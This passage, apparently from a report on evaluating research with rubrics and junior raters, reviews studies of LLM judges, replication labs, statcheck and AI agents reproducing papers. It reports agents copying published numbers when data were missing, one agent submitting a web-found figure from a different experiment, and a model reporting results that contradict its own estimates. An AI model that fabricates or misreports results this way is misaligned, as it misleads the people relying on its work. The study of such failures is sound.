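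All three types of item are checks under the four tests above. None of the items concerns whether the paper was worth writing. The conference had already selected all 20 papers for special presentation. The authors excluded pure theory, position papers, papers that needed new data from human participants and papers that depended on closed models. Much alignment research would not have qualified. The graders could also compare each submission with a published paper, which a reviewer of new research cannot do.

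Some of the hundreds of leaf items also depend on others, so their grades aren't all independent evidence. In the probe example, the script never trained probes for two of the models, so the submission failed both the item about training and the item about their accuracy. A submission without the main script automatically fails all execution and result match items, which are 56% of the total. Starace and colleagues put items that depend on others later in the list, but their trees don't record these dependencies. They suggest that future rubrics might record them.

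### How the automated judge compares with human graders

Grading a submission by hand took an expert tens of hours, so the team wrote a program that uses a language model to grade submissions. For each leaf item, the model receives the paper, the item and the most relevant files from the submission, and returns a 1 or a 0 with an explanation.

To test this judge, the team hand-graded every leaf item in partial reproductions of five papers and compared the model's marks with their own. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83, against 0.49 for random marking. It cost about $66 per submission, while the team estimates that a human expert would need 12 hours and cost $1,200. A larger model, o1, reached 0.84 for $830.

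The judge did best on result match items (0.94), followed by execution items (0.82) and code development items (0.72). This order makes sense because comparing a number in a log with a number in a paper is much easier than reading a program and deciding whether it implements a method correctly.

Members of the research team, who knew the papers and the trees well, did the human grading. No junior raters took part. The team treated its own marks as correct and reported no comparison between two people grading the same submission. The 0.83 therefore measures how closely a model from early 2025 matched the team's marks. A second expert might have matched them more or less closely, and without that figure it is hard to know how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the model's errors.

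### Yes/no marks and partial credit

A rubric's author also has to decide which marks to allow. Work often half meets a criterion, and a yes/no mark can't record that. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence on what happens when raters can give a partial mark. They collected 101 questions like those people give to AI systems that search the web and write reports, on topics from machine learning to consumer advice. People wrote between 20 and 43 criteria for each question. Nine human annotators and three language models then marked the criteria for 303 reports from three commercial systems as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

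Agreement was measured with macro F1, which is the F1 for each possible mark, averaged over the marks. With all three marks, the models' macro F1 against the human annotators was between 0.53 and 0.57. Counting "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" raised it to between 0.72 and 0.76. These figures measure how well a model agrees with a person, not how well two people agree.

Much of the increase also comes from guessing being more successful when there are fewer marks to choose from. A grader who guessed, but used each mark as often as the humans did, would get a macro F1 of about 0.33 with three marks and 0.5 with two. That difference accounts for 17 of the roughly 19 points by which the models' average rose. Correcting for guessing in the way kappa does gives the models an average of about 0.32 with three marks and 0.46 with two. On this rough measure, the models still did better with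 yes/no marks, but by less than in the raw scores.

The authors got yes/no marks by merging two of the original marks after the annotators had finished. Annotators who had to choose between yes and no might have called some half-met criteria satisfied, and they might have drawn that line in different places. Merging the marks lowered the three systems' scores from 68%, 66% and 57% to 62%, 60% and 49%, but did not change their order.

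The wording of the items also affected agreement. Adding short examples in brackets to the criteria raised the yes/no agreement by 1 to 3 points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. The human raters presumably used the original wording, so part of the drop may have come from changes in the criteria's meaning.

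Relative to the number of criteria of each kind, people and models disagreed slightly more about references and about how well a report drew its sources together, and less about mandatory criteria. Even on a yes-or-no form, raters need some judgment to decide whether a report makes adequate use of a source, while it is easy to check whether the report mentions it.

### Human raters with one overall rating or several

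A direct test of splitting an evaluation would have some people rate the whole work and others rate its parts, then compare how well the raters in each group agree. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006) ran such a test in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*. They did so because NIH had refused to adopt separate ratings for grant proposals, saying that nobody had compared the two methods on scientific material.

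At scientific conventions, some participants gave each talk a single overall rating, and others rated it on five criteria. Those using the five criteria agreed with each other more in four of six sessions. The difference was statistically significant in three of those four, and also across all six sessions combined. In a second experiment, with posters, agreement was again higher for separate ratings, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. These results favour splitting, but the session counts don't show how large the effect is.

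Separate ratings also varied less in 35 of the 43 sessions the researchers compared. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging several ratings usually reduces their spread even if the raters judge no better.

Simple statistics predict that agreement should rise. Suppose that a rating consists of the talk's real quality plus the rater's error, and that the two vary equally across talks. Two raters' overall ratings then have a correlation of

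1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

Now let each rater give five ratings that all reflect the same quality, each with its own independent error, and take the average. The errors partly cancel, their variance falls to a fifth, and the correlation rises to

1 / (1 + 0.2) = 0.83

In this example, agreement rises because each rater gives more scores, not because anyone judges better. The gain shrinks if a rater's errors are correlated, as when someone who liked the speaker scores the talk too high on every criterion. If the errors on any two criteria have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average error falls only to 0.6, and agreement between raters reaches 0.63. If the errors are perfectly correlated, agreement stays at 0.5.

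An error that all the raters share, such as overrating talks with polished slides, makes them agree more and doesn't cancel out. The 2006 experiments measured only reliability. Testing validity would have required an independent measure of which talks were good.

A later paper, *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010), reports three experiments on whether ratings match what the rater cares about. People rated colleges in two experiments and job applicants in the third. They gave overall ratings, rated each characteristic separately, and chose between pairs. In the college experiments, the combined separate ratings followed the colleges' four listed characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did, but this was almost bound to happen because the combined ratings consist only of ratings of those characteristics.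 The comparison with paired choices is more informative. The combined ratings matched the order implied by people's choices better than the overall ratings did when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60.

In all three experiments, participants preferred giving overall ratings. The researchers suspected that overall ratings make it easier to use appealing but illegitimate criteria. The experiment with job applicants gave this idea some support, because participants generally distinguished more sharply between relevant and irrelevant characteristics when they gave separate ratings.

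For research, this could count for or against splitting. A reviewer who gives only an overall rating can favor a famous laboratory without admitting it. An experienced reviewer can also use that freedom to mark down a paper because something about the setup seems wrong, even though no criterion mentions it. A rubric restricts both. Under NIH's current framework, reviewers keep some of the freedom, since they score importance and rigor separately but still choose the overall impact score themselves.

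### A comparison in which splitting made grades worse

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compares five ways of having a language model grade open-ended answers. In the simplest, the model gave a grade using one rubric that described every possible score. Two other methods split the work. In criteria decomposition, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the rubric into a tree of two or three criteria, each with three sub-criteria, and the researchers tuned the weights on artificial examples. In the list-of-items method, the grading model marked expert-written items one at a time with a 1 or a 0, and the researchers added up the marks.

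The table gives the average distance between the model's grade and the experts' grade, as a share of the scale, so lower is better. Each cell shows the single rubric's figure on the left and the split version's on the right. The model graded school essays and responses to harmful requests with the tree, and biology answers and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA with the list.

| Grading model | Essays (tree) | Harmful requests (tree) | Biology answers (list) | DNA orders (list) |
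|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 → 0.180 | 0.133 → 0.387 | 0.263 → 0.155 | 0.060 → 0.081 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 → 0.167 | 0.146 → 0.251 | 0.175 → 0.148 | 0.105 → 0.131 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 → 0.142 | 0.114 → 0.218 | 0.152 → 0.136 | 0.041 → 0.086 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 → 0.155 | 0.105 → 0.196 | 0.131 → 0.146 | 0.045 → 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 → 0.136 | 0.098 → 0.235 | 0.120 → 0.144 | 0.038 → 0.086 |

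Splitting made the grades less accurate in 17 of the 20 comparisons. The differences were large for harmful requests. The biology comparisons used only 48 answers, and their margins of error overlap, though only barely for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The report's headline figure, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single rubric with weaker grading models, so it doesn't measure the effect of splitting.

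These results seem to contradict the experiments at conventions, but the two tests differ in several ways. First, Dev and colleagues measured whether a grade matched the experts' grade, not whether graders agreed with one another. The experts had graded each essay as a whole, on a six-point scale, so a method that also grades the whole essay has an advantage in predicting their grades. If the experts' overall impressions included things that no criterion mentioned, the tree would leave them out, which is a fault only if those things should have counted.

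The material may also have suited a single verdict, because whether a model complied with a harmful request is close to a single question. A response that refuses politely but discusses the topic at length may meet several of nine sub-criteria and get a middling score, while the human graders see a refusal. Reproducing a paper, by contrast, has many parts that can succeed or fail separately.

Who wrote the items probably matters too. The tree, which a language model wrote, did worse for every model on both tasks. In all three cases where splitting helped, biologists had written the lists.

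All three also involved smaller models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the whole rubric at once. The report suggests that small models struggle to keep track of many criteria at once. Starace and colleagues similarly expected that a better judge would need a less finely split tree. When they merged everything below the third level of one tree into larger items, grading one submission cost a tenth as much and the score barely changed, but they also saw cases where merging worked badly. All the graders in both studies are older models, and today's may need even less splitting.

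None of these studies tested whether splitting helps junior raters, the people it is meant for, as it helps the small models. Dev and colleagues recruited a few non-experts, three administrative assistants for the essays and three research assistants with at most introductory biology for the biology answers. Their average errors were 0.159 and 0.187, somewhat worse than GPT-4.1's 0.134 and 0.120. But all six used the single rubric. Giving the research assistants the biologists' list, one item at a time, would have been a small but direct test of the checking claim.

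The winning method in the RAND results had a rubric, so those results don't count against written criteria in general. In early trials for *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which compares AI-written papers with the originals, simply asking a model for its verdict hardly distinguished good papers from bad ones. Using a rubric for each section separated them better. It is still unclear how finely to split an evaluation, and the answer seems to depend on the grader and the task.

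### Who writes the rubric

Each rubric tree in *PaperBench* took several weeks to write. Two research engineers drafted it, colleagues reviewed it over several rounds, and then one of the original paper's authors checked it and cleared up ambiguities. Starace and colleagues put the work at "many tens of hours" per paper. They contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would take part, and they found it hard to train others to write rubrics of the same quality.

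The split was supposed to save some of that effort. The engineers did the drafting, but only someone who understood the paper deeply could say which details mattered. The 15-minute limit for leaf items is also set for a grader who already knows the paper. If five junior raters share the items, all five have to read the paper first.

Whether a tree saves senior time depends on how often people reuse it. Suppose it takes 40 hours of senior time to build and lets junior raters take over 10 of the 12 hours needed to grade a submission. After four submissions, it has saved as much senior time as it took to build. The *PaperBench* team ran its agents 646 times, about 32 times per paper, and at that rate a tree would save a net 280 senior hours. An AI system in training might attempt the same task far more often. A journal reviews a paper only once or a few times, so spending 40 hours on a tree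 to save part of a four-hour review would make no sense. Journals therefore have to use criteria that apply to many papers.

Less specialised people can write items for less specialised work. The criteria writers for *ResearchRubrics* had a strong technical background but were not specialists in each question's field. Its questions resemble those of an ordinary user, and a well-informed person can say what a good answer should contain. One person drafted the criteria, another reviewed them and a third made the final changes. The whole benchmark took over 2,800 hours, or about 28 per question. In the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), professional fields are the only category in which experts wrote the rubrics for every benchmark.

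Having a language model write the rubric would save time. Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 were very good at summarising papers but could not produce a reliable rubric tree from start to finish. Those models are now old, and newer results are mixed. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi report that models reliably write understandable criteria that suit the task, and can apply the criteria they write. But they may still disagree with people about what matters.

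An example from school biology shows how this can happen. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) replaced teachers' rubrics for short answers with model-written ones and found that scoring was not consistently as accurate. In one case, the teacher's rubric assessed the number and variety of scientific questions a student had written, while the model's emphasised depth of understanding and particular biological concepts. The model had no information about the purpose of the exercise, and its rubric would have graded students on something else, even though it looked better and had more detail and examples.

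For research, the closest study is *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* by Hong, Li and colleagues (2026). They describe it as the first systematic evaluation, to their knowledge, of model-written rubrics for reproducing papers, and they turn the rubrics into checklists to evaluate them. They say benchmarks like *PaperBench* are hard to extend because expert effort is costly. Having a model compare a paper directly with a folder of code doesn't easily solve this problem, because they report that models tend to hallucinate when doing so.

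A compromise is to let a model draft the rubric and have a person correct it. For *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics from the original papers and the researchers revised them where necessary. Reviewing a draft is much quicker than writing one, but it may not catch the important mistakes. Sharma and colleagues avoided model-written drafts because they feared that reviewers would accept the draft's view of what matters and check only the details. The RAND study gives some reason for that fear. A person checked the wording and weights of the trees that o4-mini had written and found nothing to change, but those trees did worse than the plain rubric for every model.

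Reviewers would be more likely to notice such a failure if they tested the draft on work they had already judged. A senior researcher could grade ten submissions as wholes, have junior raters grade the same ten with the draft, and examine the submissions where the grades differ most. Some differences would come from a missing item or a wrong weight, and others from a mistake by the senior researcher. At 12 hours per submission, this would add 120 hours to the time spent on the tree. Under the same assumptions, it would then take 16 submissions rather than four for the tree to save as much time as was spent on it.

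## Can junior raters check code and reproduce results?

The rubric studies did not include junior raters, but economics journals have relied on undergraduates to check code since 2019. The American Economic Association (AEA) gives an empirical paper final acceptance only after a lab at Cornell University has examined its replication package, which contains the data, code and instructions needed to reproduce the paper's results. Getting the reported results from the authors' own data and code is called computational reproducibility.

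Undergraduates do almost all of the lab's checks. According to the AEA Data Editor, 201 students have taken part, and the lab has written 4,470 reports on about 2,791 manuscripts. Of these reports, 573 are on short conference papers, which get only a cursory review.

### The replication lab at Cornell

The economist Lars Vilhuber became the AEA's first data editor in 2018 and set up the lab. Vilhuber, Son and colleagues (2022) describe how it works in *Teaching for large-scale Reproducibility Verification*. The lab recruits from the whole campus. Applicants need some experience with a statistical program that economists use, such as Stata, but they don't have to be skilled programmers. Experience with general languages such as Java or C++ proved less useful. In two recruitment rounds, the lab picked 21 of 48 applicants for training. At the end of 2021 it paid $13.45 an hour for up to ten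 hours a week.

Training takes about 20 hours. It starts with lectures on where data come from, how to track changes to files and how to write the report. Students then work through three practice cases:

1. The first is an invented article with a single table. Its Stata code needs an add-on that the instructions don't mention, so it fails. Students have to recognise the error, fix it and document both the problem and the solution. They also have to download a dataset that the authors may not redistribute.
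2. The second is a real article that uses MATLAB, a program outside most students' comfort zone. The code for cleaning the data and for some of the figures is missing, and students have to notice this.
3. The third is a real article based on confidential Scandinavian records. Students can't run any code, so they work out from the text and the instructions whether the authors have described and cited all their data.

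For each case, students discuss their work with a more experienced undergraduate, submit a report and get feedback individually and as a group. The lab then starts them on easier real cases. Vilhuber, Sachdev and Nizard estimate in *Practical Training in Reproducible Methods for Undergraduates* that students pick up many of the skills they need within about five articles.

In a real case, the student first compares the authors' instructions with the manuscript and the files, lists every data source, looks for missing code, and notes what software and computing power the package needs. Senior members of the lab may then pass the case to a more experienced student, or to an outside partner who has access to the data. Usually the original student keeps it, runs the code as the authors instruct, and compares the output with the tables and figures in the manuscript.

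The final report follows a template with stock wording for common problems, but the student also describes in their own words what they did and what went wrong. A more experienced student and then the data editor review the report before it goes to the authors. Most reports ask the authors to improve something.

Even this procedure leaves some decisions to the students' judgment, such as whether to stop a program that has run for twice as long as the authors said it would, or how much manual work is too much. The students discuss all their open cases with supervisors twice a week, and they make more of these decisions alone as they gain experience.

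On its page *AEA Data Editor*, the Labor Dynamics Institute, which runs the lab, lists what the lab checks: data citations and descriptions of where the data came from, the availability of data and code, and computational reproducibility. The students don't have to evaluate the research itself, such as whether the question matters or the method suits it, because editors have already accepted each paper on condition that its package passes. The list also doesn't include searching the code for mistakes. Vilhuber and his co-authors concede that packages "may be reproducible, but wrong", though they point out that a complete package makes it easier for others to find the mistakes later.

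The lab has not published an error rate for its students. Vilhuber and colleagues explain that measuring how efficient students become would be difficult, because papers vary so much in difficulty and the lab doesn't assign them at random. Accuracy would be easier to measure. The lab could give the same package to two students who don't know about each other, or plant faults in real packages, as it does in the first practice case.

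Some indirect evidence suggests that the checks work. In several older studies, at least half of economics packages failed to reproduce their papers fully. Brodeur, Sung and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 110 papers, mostly from journals that run their own checks, and found that over 85% were fully reproducible (*Assessing Reproducibility in Economics Using Standardized Crowd-sourced Analysis*). However, the studies covered different journals and years and used different definitions, so the checks may explain only part of the improvement.

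The evidence on senior time is better. In one recent year, the lab received 529 requests for reports. Even if the data editor had spent 2,000 hours on nothing else, he would have spent less than four hours per report, including his share of the training and meetings. The lab also has an assistant editor and graduate students to supervise the undergraduates. If the AEA's whole budget for these activities went to checking manuscripts, each manuscript would cost about $750 to check.

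### Four tasks of rising difficulty

Checking an empirical analysis involves at least four tasks:

1. Running the code means getting the authors' programs to finish on another computer.
2. Matching the output means comparing the numbers that come out with those in the paper.
3. Finding coding errors means checking whether the programs do what the authors intended.
4. Judging the analysis means deciding whether a correct version of it would answer the paper's question.

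A rater can complete the first two tasks without learning anything about the other two. *REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a published paper whose code assigned the same value to people recorded as white and people recorded as "other". When other researchers fixed this, the main findings changed significantly. Code with a mistake like that can run without crashing and print exactly the numbers in the paper. To find the mistake, a rater has to read the relevant line and know what the variable is supposed to mean.

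The Cornell lab shows that supervised undergraduates can routinely do the first two tasks, but it provides little evidence about the others. We also can't tell from its work how often two students would reach the same verdict, because normally only one runs each package.

### How closely student assessors agree

The Social Science Reproduction Platform, a website where people record their attempts to reproduce published results, offers some evidence on agreement. Most of these people are students, mainly in graduate school, who do it as coursework. An assessor chooses a table or figure and scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 1 means no data or code are available, 5 means the result can be reproduced from data the authors had already processed, and 10 means it can be reproduced from the raw data.

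Brodeur, Sung and colleagues analysed the first 487 reproductions, which cover 380 papers. In about 30% of the economics papers, every assessed result was reproducible. Excluding papers that assessors abandoned because they could not find usable data or code raises this share to 69%.

Only 37 of the 330 economics papers have more than one assessment. Among these, a paper's highest and lowest scores differ by 2.92 points on average, which seems large on a ten-point scale. Part of the gap arises because assessors chose different tables from the same paper. The authors plan to measure reliability properly when more papers have several assessments.

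The scale also makes the gap hard to interpret. A result counts as reproducible if it scores 5, 9 or 10. Scores from 6 to 8 mean the authors supplied more material than a 5 requires, but the result can't necessarily be reproduced. Assessors who give a 5 and a 10 therefore agree that the result reproduces, even though their scores are further apart than those of assessors who disagree by giving an 8 and a 9.

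Assessors apparently found the scale confusing too. They gave 38 tables and figures a score of 3, 4 or 8, which should mean that the result didn't reproduce, but also reported that it did. Brodeur, Sung and their co-authors corrected these scores before analysing them. Separate yes/no questions about whether the raw data are available, whether the code runs and whether the numbers match would probably have avoided the contradiction. In a rubric tree, these questions would be leaf items and the score would be the branch above them.

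### Searching for errors with and without ChatGPT

The best evidence on the third task comes from a randomised experiment. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) divided 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, into 103 teams at seven events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published social science paper, search its code for errors, and suggest two robustness checks (additional analyses that test whether a finding is credible). The organisers had chosen 12 papers that they already knew contained coding errors.

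One group of teams worked without AI, and a second could use ChatGPT however they liked. In the third group, ChatGPT led the work. Those teams were not allowed to read the paper or look at the code and data, and had to pass everything through ChatGPT.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
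| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Suggested two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

A major error is one that could affect the paper's claims, such as a mistake in building the outcome variable. Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams, a statistically significant difference, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the number of minor errors they found. Nearly all the human-only teams also reproduced the published results, even though the code contained known errors, so a successful rerun is little evidence that the code is correct.

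ChatGPT didn't help the AI-assisted teams reproduce more results, and they missed more of the errors that mattered, which is a reason for caution about giving junior raters an AI assistant. The teams may have relied on ChatGPT instead of reading the code closely, but the experiment can't confirm this. In later discussions, AI-assisted participants said they had given ChatGPT small tasks, such as finding files, and handled the conceptual work themselves.

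The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now very old, and its rules for AI-led teams were more restrictive than anyone would choose in practice. The 37% is therefore a poor guide to what an AI system can do today. The drop in major errors may be more likely to persist with newer models if it came from how people divide their attention. Repeating the experiment with current models would be valuable.

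AI-assisted teams with more AI experience found errors faster, but with p-values of about 0.07 and few teams in each group, the difference could be due to chance. It also does not show whether research experience helps, because the organisers randomised access to ChatGPT, not seniority, and many teams could draw on people of different ranks. A test of the checking claim would put undergraduates in some teams and professors in others, and compare the errors they find.

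Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues suggest that trained research assistants or undergraduates, rather than senior researchers, could supervise a better AI system. They didn't test this, but other researchers have since tried something similar.

### What AI agents can now reproduce

AI agents have become very good at the first two tasks. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets a paper's code and data and has to answer questions by running the code. When the benchmark appeared in 2024, the best agent solved 19% of the hardest version. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) corrected faults in the benchmark and found that the best agent now solves all 39 tasks, while the next four solve 97.4%.

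They also tested whether an agent helps people reproduce results. Five of the researchers, all with master's degrees in data science and experience of this work, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 machine-learning and social science papers. They made 25 attempts by hand and 25 with an agent running GPT-5.4. The manual sessions took 2.11 times as long as those with the agent, and five of them hit the three-hour limit, which no session with the agent did. The agent needed no help beyond being started up in 19 of its 25 sessions.

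These evaluators are somewhat more qualified than a typical junior rater, but their results suggest that an assisted rater can get through many more packages. The results don't show that the verdicts were right, because the study's only answer key was the numbers in the papers.

Agents do worse with untidy packages. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) built SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 papers, with names and titles removed. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, but it got every task right for only 78% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% of the tasks right, and every task right for 35.8% of the papers. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 97.4% on the corrected CORE-Bench, where packages come from a site that requires authors to make their code easy to run. Some of that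 gap may come from the two teams setting up their agents differently.

Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the correct answer was to say so. Both agents did this every time when they had only the package. When they also had the paper, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because the agents tended to copy the published number. With a prompt that encouraged them to look for results close to the published ones, Claude Code scored 70% and Codex 60%. Claude Code did about as badly with an ordinary prompt as with the leading one, so having the paper seems to have been enough to mislead it. With only ten tasks and three runs of each, small differences mean little.

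The danger is greater for systems that try again whenever their output differs from the published result. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes code, runs it, and revises it after an error or a mismatch. The model has to guess at choices the original authors left unstated, such as how they handled missing values. Repeated revision may recover those choices, or it may find another combination that happens to give the same number.

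This suggests that the agent could run the package without seeing the paper, and a junior rater or a short program could then compare the agent's output with the published tables. In the tests by Alizadeh and colleagues, withholding the paper lowered Claude Code's overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

Junior raters also need to know which of the agent's runs to check by hand, and the log of what the agent did is a better guide than its own confidence. Nadgir and colleagues found that agents reported an average confidence of 32.1% when 93% of their answers were correct, and their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they found the cause of a problem and fixed it directly, compared with 67.8% when they abandoned the paper's code and wrote their own. In one run, an agent found its input folder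 empty, searched the web for the paper's results, and submitted a number from a different experiment. A junior rater could spot a rewrite or a web search in the log without understanding the research, and send those runs for a closer look.

Agents have a weaker record at judging whether a paper and its code agree. Hu and colleagues gave agents 112 social science papers with their packages and asked them to score each paper's reproducibility. A 1 meant the main findings couldn't be reproduced, a 2 meant minor errors in the code, a 3 meant problems such as rounding, and a 4 meant the findings could be reproduced fully. The best existing agent chose the correct score for 21.4% of the papers, and an agent the team built for this task reached 36.6%. Giving every paper a 4 would have been correct for 43%, since 48 of the papers deserved that score. *PaperRepro* (2026) reports the best overall performance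 on this benchmark with a newer multi-agent system.

The agents Hu and colleagues tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and today's would probably do better. But in the more recent studies by Nadgir, Alizadeh and their co-authors, agents only had to reproduce results, not look for mistakes in the original code, so their high scores don't show that a machine can do the third task. Until someone tests this, finding coding errors is the most useful thing a junior rater could do with the time that agents save. The 2024 experiment suggests that raters should read the code themselves before asking an AI system about it.

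### Judging whether the analysis answers the question

The fourth task remains difficult even when experienced people direct the work. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 carry out complete social science studies on four datasets. In 100 runs, the model controlled every stage. In another 100, fixed programs prepared the data and calculated the estimates, and a person had to approve the research question, the strategy for identifying a causal effect, and the decision to publish. Three experts then assessed each result.

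| | Model alone | Fixed programs and human approval |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical failure | 72% | 16% |
| The data could answer the question | 37% | 83% |
| The causal strategy was credible | 31% | 65% |
| The reported results matched the estimates | 29% | 78% |

The improvement is large, but people and fixed programs both contributed to it. A smaller experiment with 80 runs suggests that each helps independently. Even with both, 35% of studies lacked a credible causal strategy. At least 19 of those 35 percentage points did not count as critical failures, so the 16% critical failure rate understates the problems in the approved studies.

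A typical problem arises when a paper estimates a policy's effect by comparing a region that adopted the policy with one that didn't. The comparison shows the effect only if the two regions would otherwise have changed in the same way. Rerunning the code can't establish that, so someone who knows enough about the regions has to judge whether it is plausible.

The three experts agreed fairly well (average Cohen's kappa of 0.67), so the fourth task isn't simply a matter of taste. But no juniors rated the same studies, and Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how the people who approved each stage made their decisions. The 2024 experiment provides a hint that less senior people can do part of this work. Every human-only and AI-assisted team suggested at least one good robustness check, meaning one that bore on whether the paper's strategy was valid. However, those teams could include professors,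 and suggesting a relevant test is easier than deciding whether a paper's argument fails without it.

The last row of the table is more encouraging for junior raters. When the model worked alone, 71% of its studies reported results that didn't match its own estimates. Comparing a sentence with a number in a log is a simple check, and it may catch far more errors in research written by AI systems than in peer-reviewed economics papers.

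### Reruns of machine-learning and alignment papers

Most of this evidence comes from social science, where the analysis often takes minutes on an ordinary computer. In machine learning, reproducing the main result may require training a large model for weeks. The studies of agents largely avoided such long runs. Hu and colleagues included only papers that could be rerun in under two hours, and the people who worked with GPT-5.4 had to reproduce only one result per paper, within three hours.

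The time and money needed to reproduce a result vary widely within alignment research. Training the invented lie-detecting probe on three small models might take an afternoon. Repeating a study that trains a frontier model to hide its goals could cost more than the rest of the evaluation. Some results also depend on a commercial model that its developer has since changed or withdrawn.

Economists face a similar problem with confidential data, and the third practice case at Cornell shows one response. A junior rater who can't rerun an experiment can still check whether the authors supplied all the code and settings, whether the training logs contain the reported numbers, and whether the last step, which produces the table from saved model outputs and needs little compute, works. These checks are weaker than a full rerun because the rater has to trust the logs. The rater should therefore report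 which parts nobody has run.

Randomness makes reproducing results harder. Training usually starts from random numbers, which the software generates from a number called a seed. With a different seed, the same code gives a slightly different result. Alizadeh and colleagues avoided this problem by including only results that were identical in three runs. For other results, someone has to decide how close a new result must be to the original to count as a match.

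Suppose that the probe's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and that the paper reports 95% from one run. If the rater averages k new runs, the standard deviation of the difference between the published figure and that average is

1 × √(1 + 1/k)

With a single new run, the standard deviation is 1.41 points. The invented rubric accepted any accuracy from 93% to 97%, and about one honest rerun in six would fall outside that range. With five new runs, the standard deviation drops to 1.10 points and about one honest check in fourteen would fail, but the check takes five times as much compute.

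If the authors tried ten seeds and reported the best, the published figure would be about 1.5 points too high on average, and roughly a third of single reruns would fail even though the code was correct. To tell this apart from bad luck, a junior rater could run ten seeds and see whether the published figure lies at the top of the range. A senior rater would have to set the tolerance and the number of seeds once for each kind of experiment, and junior raters or agents could then apply them to every paper they have the resources to rerun.

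## Can junior raters check statistics and citations?

A rater who can't run a paper's code can still check some of its numbers against one another. Many papers report a statistical test as three numbers. The test statistic measures how far the data depart from what we would expect if there were no effect. The degrees of freedom roughly reflect how much data went into the test. The p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least that extreme if there were no effect. For a given test, the first two numbers determine the third, so anyone with a calculator can check whether the reported p-value matches the other two.

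### Recomputing a p-value

Suppose that a paper reports t(28) = 2.0, p < .05, which means a t-test with 28 degrees of freedom and a test statistic of 2.0. A rater would check it like this:

1. Recompute the p-value. For these numbers it is 0.055, which is not below 0.05.
2. Allow for rounding. A reported 2.0 could stand for anything from 1.95 to 2.05, and the p-value could then lie anywhere from 0.0498 to 0.0613. Part of that range is below 0.05, so the result passes.
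3. If the numbers still conflict, see whether the authors used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. In the usual case this halves the p-value.
4. If nothing explains the conflict, see whether the reported and recomputed values fall on different sides of 0.05. If they do, the mistake may have changed the paper's conclusion.

The example comes from Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. They ran a free program called statcheck, which follows much the same steps, on 30,717 psychology articles. It found readable test results in 16,695 of them. About half of those articles (49.6%) had at least one p-value that didn't match its test, and 12.9% had a mismatch that changed whether the result was significant at the 0.05 level. Of the 258,105 p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent, and 1.4% were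 inconsistent in a way that changed significance.

Other samples give similar figures. In *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, Etemady and Roettger found at least one mismatch in 49% of articles that used such tests. *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* reports a share of 63% across several psychology journals.

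A mismatch doesn't reveal which of the three numbers is wrong. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of an author who types F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001 when the statistic was 12.03. The recomputed p-value is about 0.31, which looks like a serious error, although the published p-value is correct. Someone has to check the authors' software output to find out which number is wrong.

All these articles had been through peer review, so experienced reviewers either missed the mismatches or never looked for them. A study could score junior raters on finding such mismatches by redoing the arithmetic, without needing a senior rater's verdict, which is possible for few other parts of an evaluation.

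### False alarms and missed results

Nuijten and colleagues tested statcheck against an earlier check in which people had extracted 1,148 results from 49 articles by hand. The program detected 775 of these (67.5%). It missed most of the rest because they were in tables or had another number between the test statistic and the p-value.

The program flagged 56 of the 775 results. Eleven of those flags concerned p-values printed as .000, which the human checkers had accepted. Another 11 were false alarms, because the authors had adjusted their p-values for running several tests. These false alarms made up about a fifth of the flags but only 1.4% of all results. Statcheck's website reports an accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9%, depending on the settings. Accuracy can be this high even with many false alarms, because most results are consistent and each one the program passes counts as correct.

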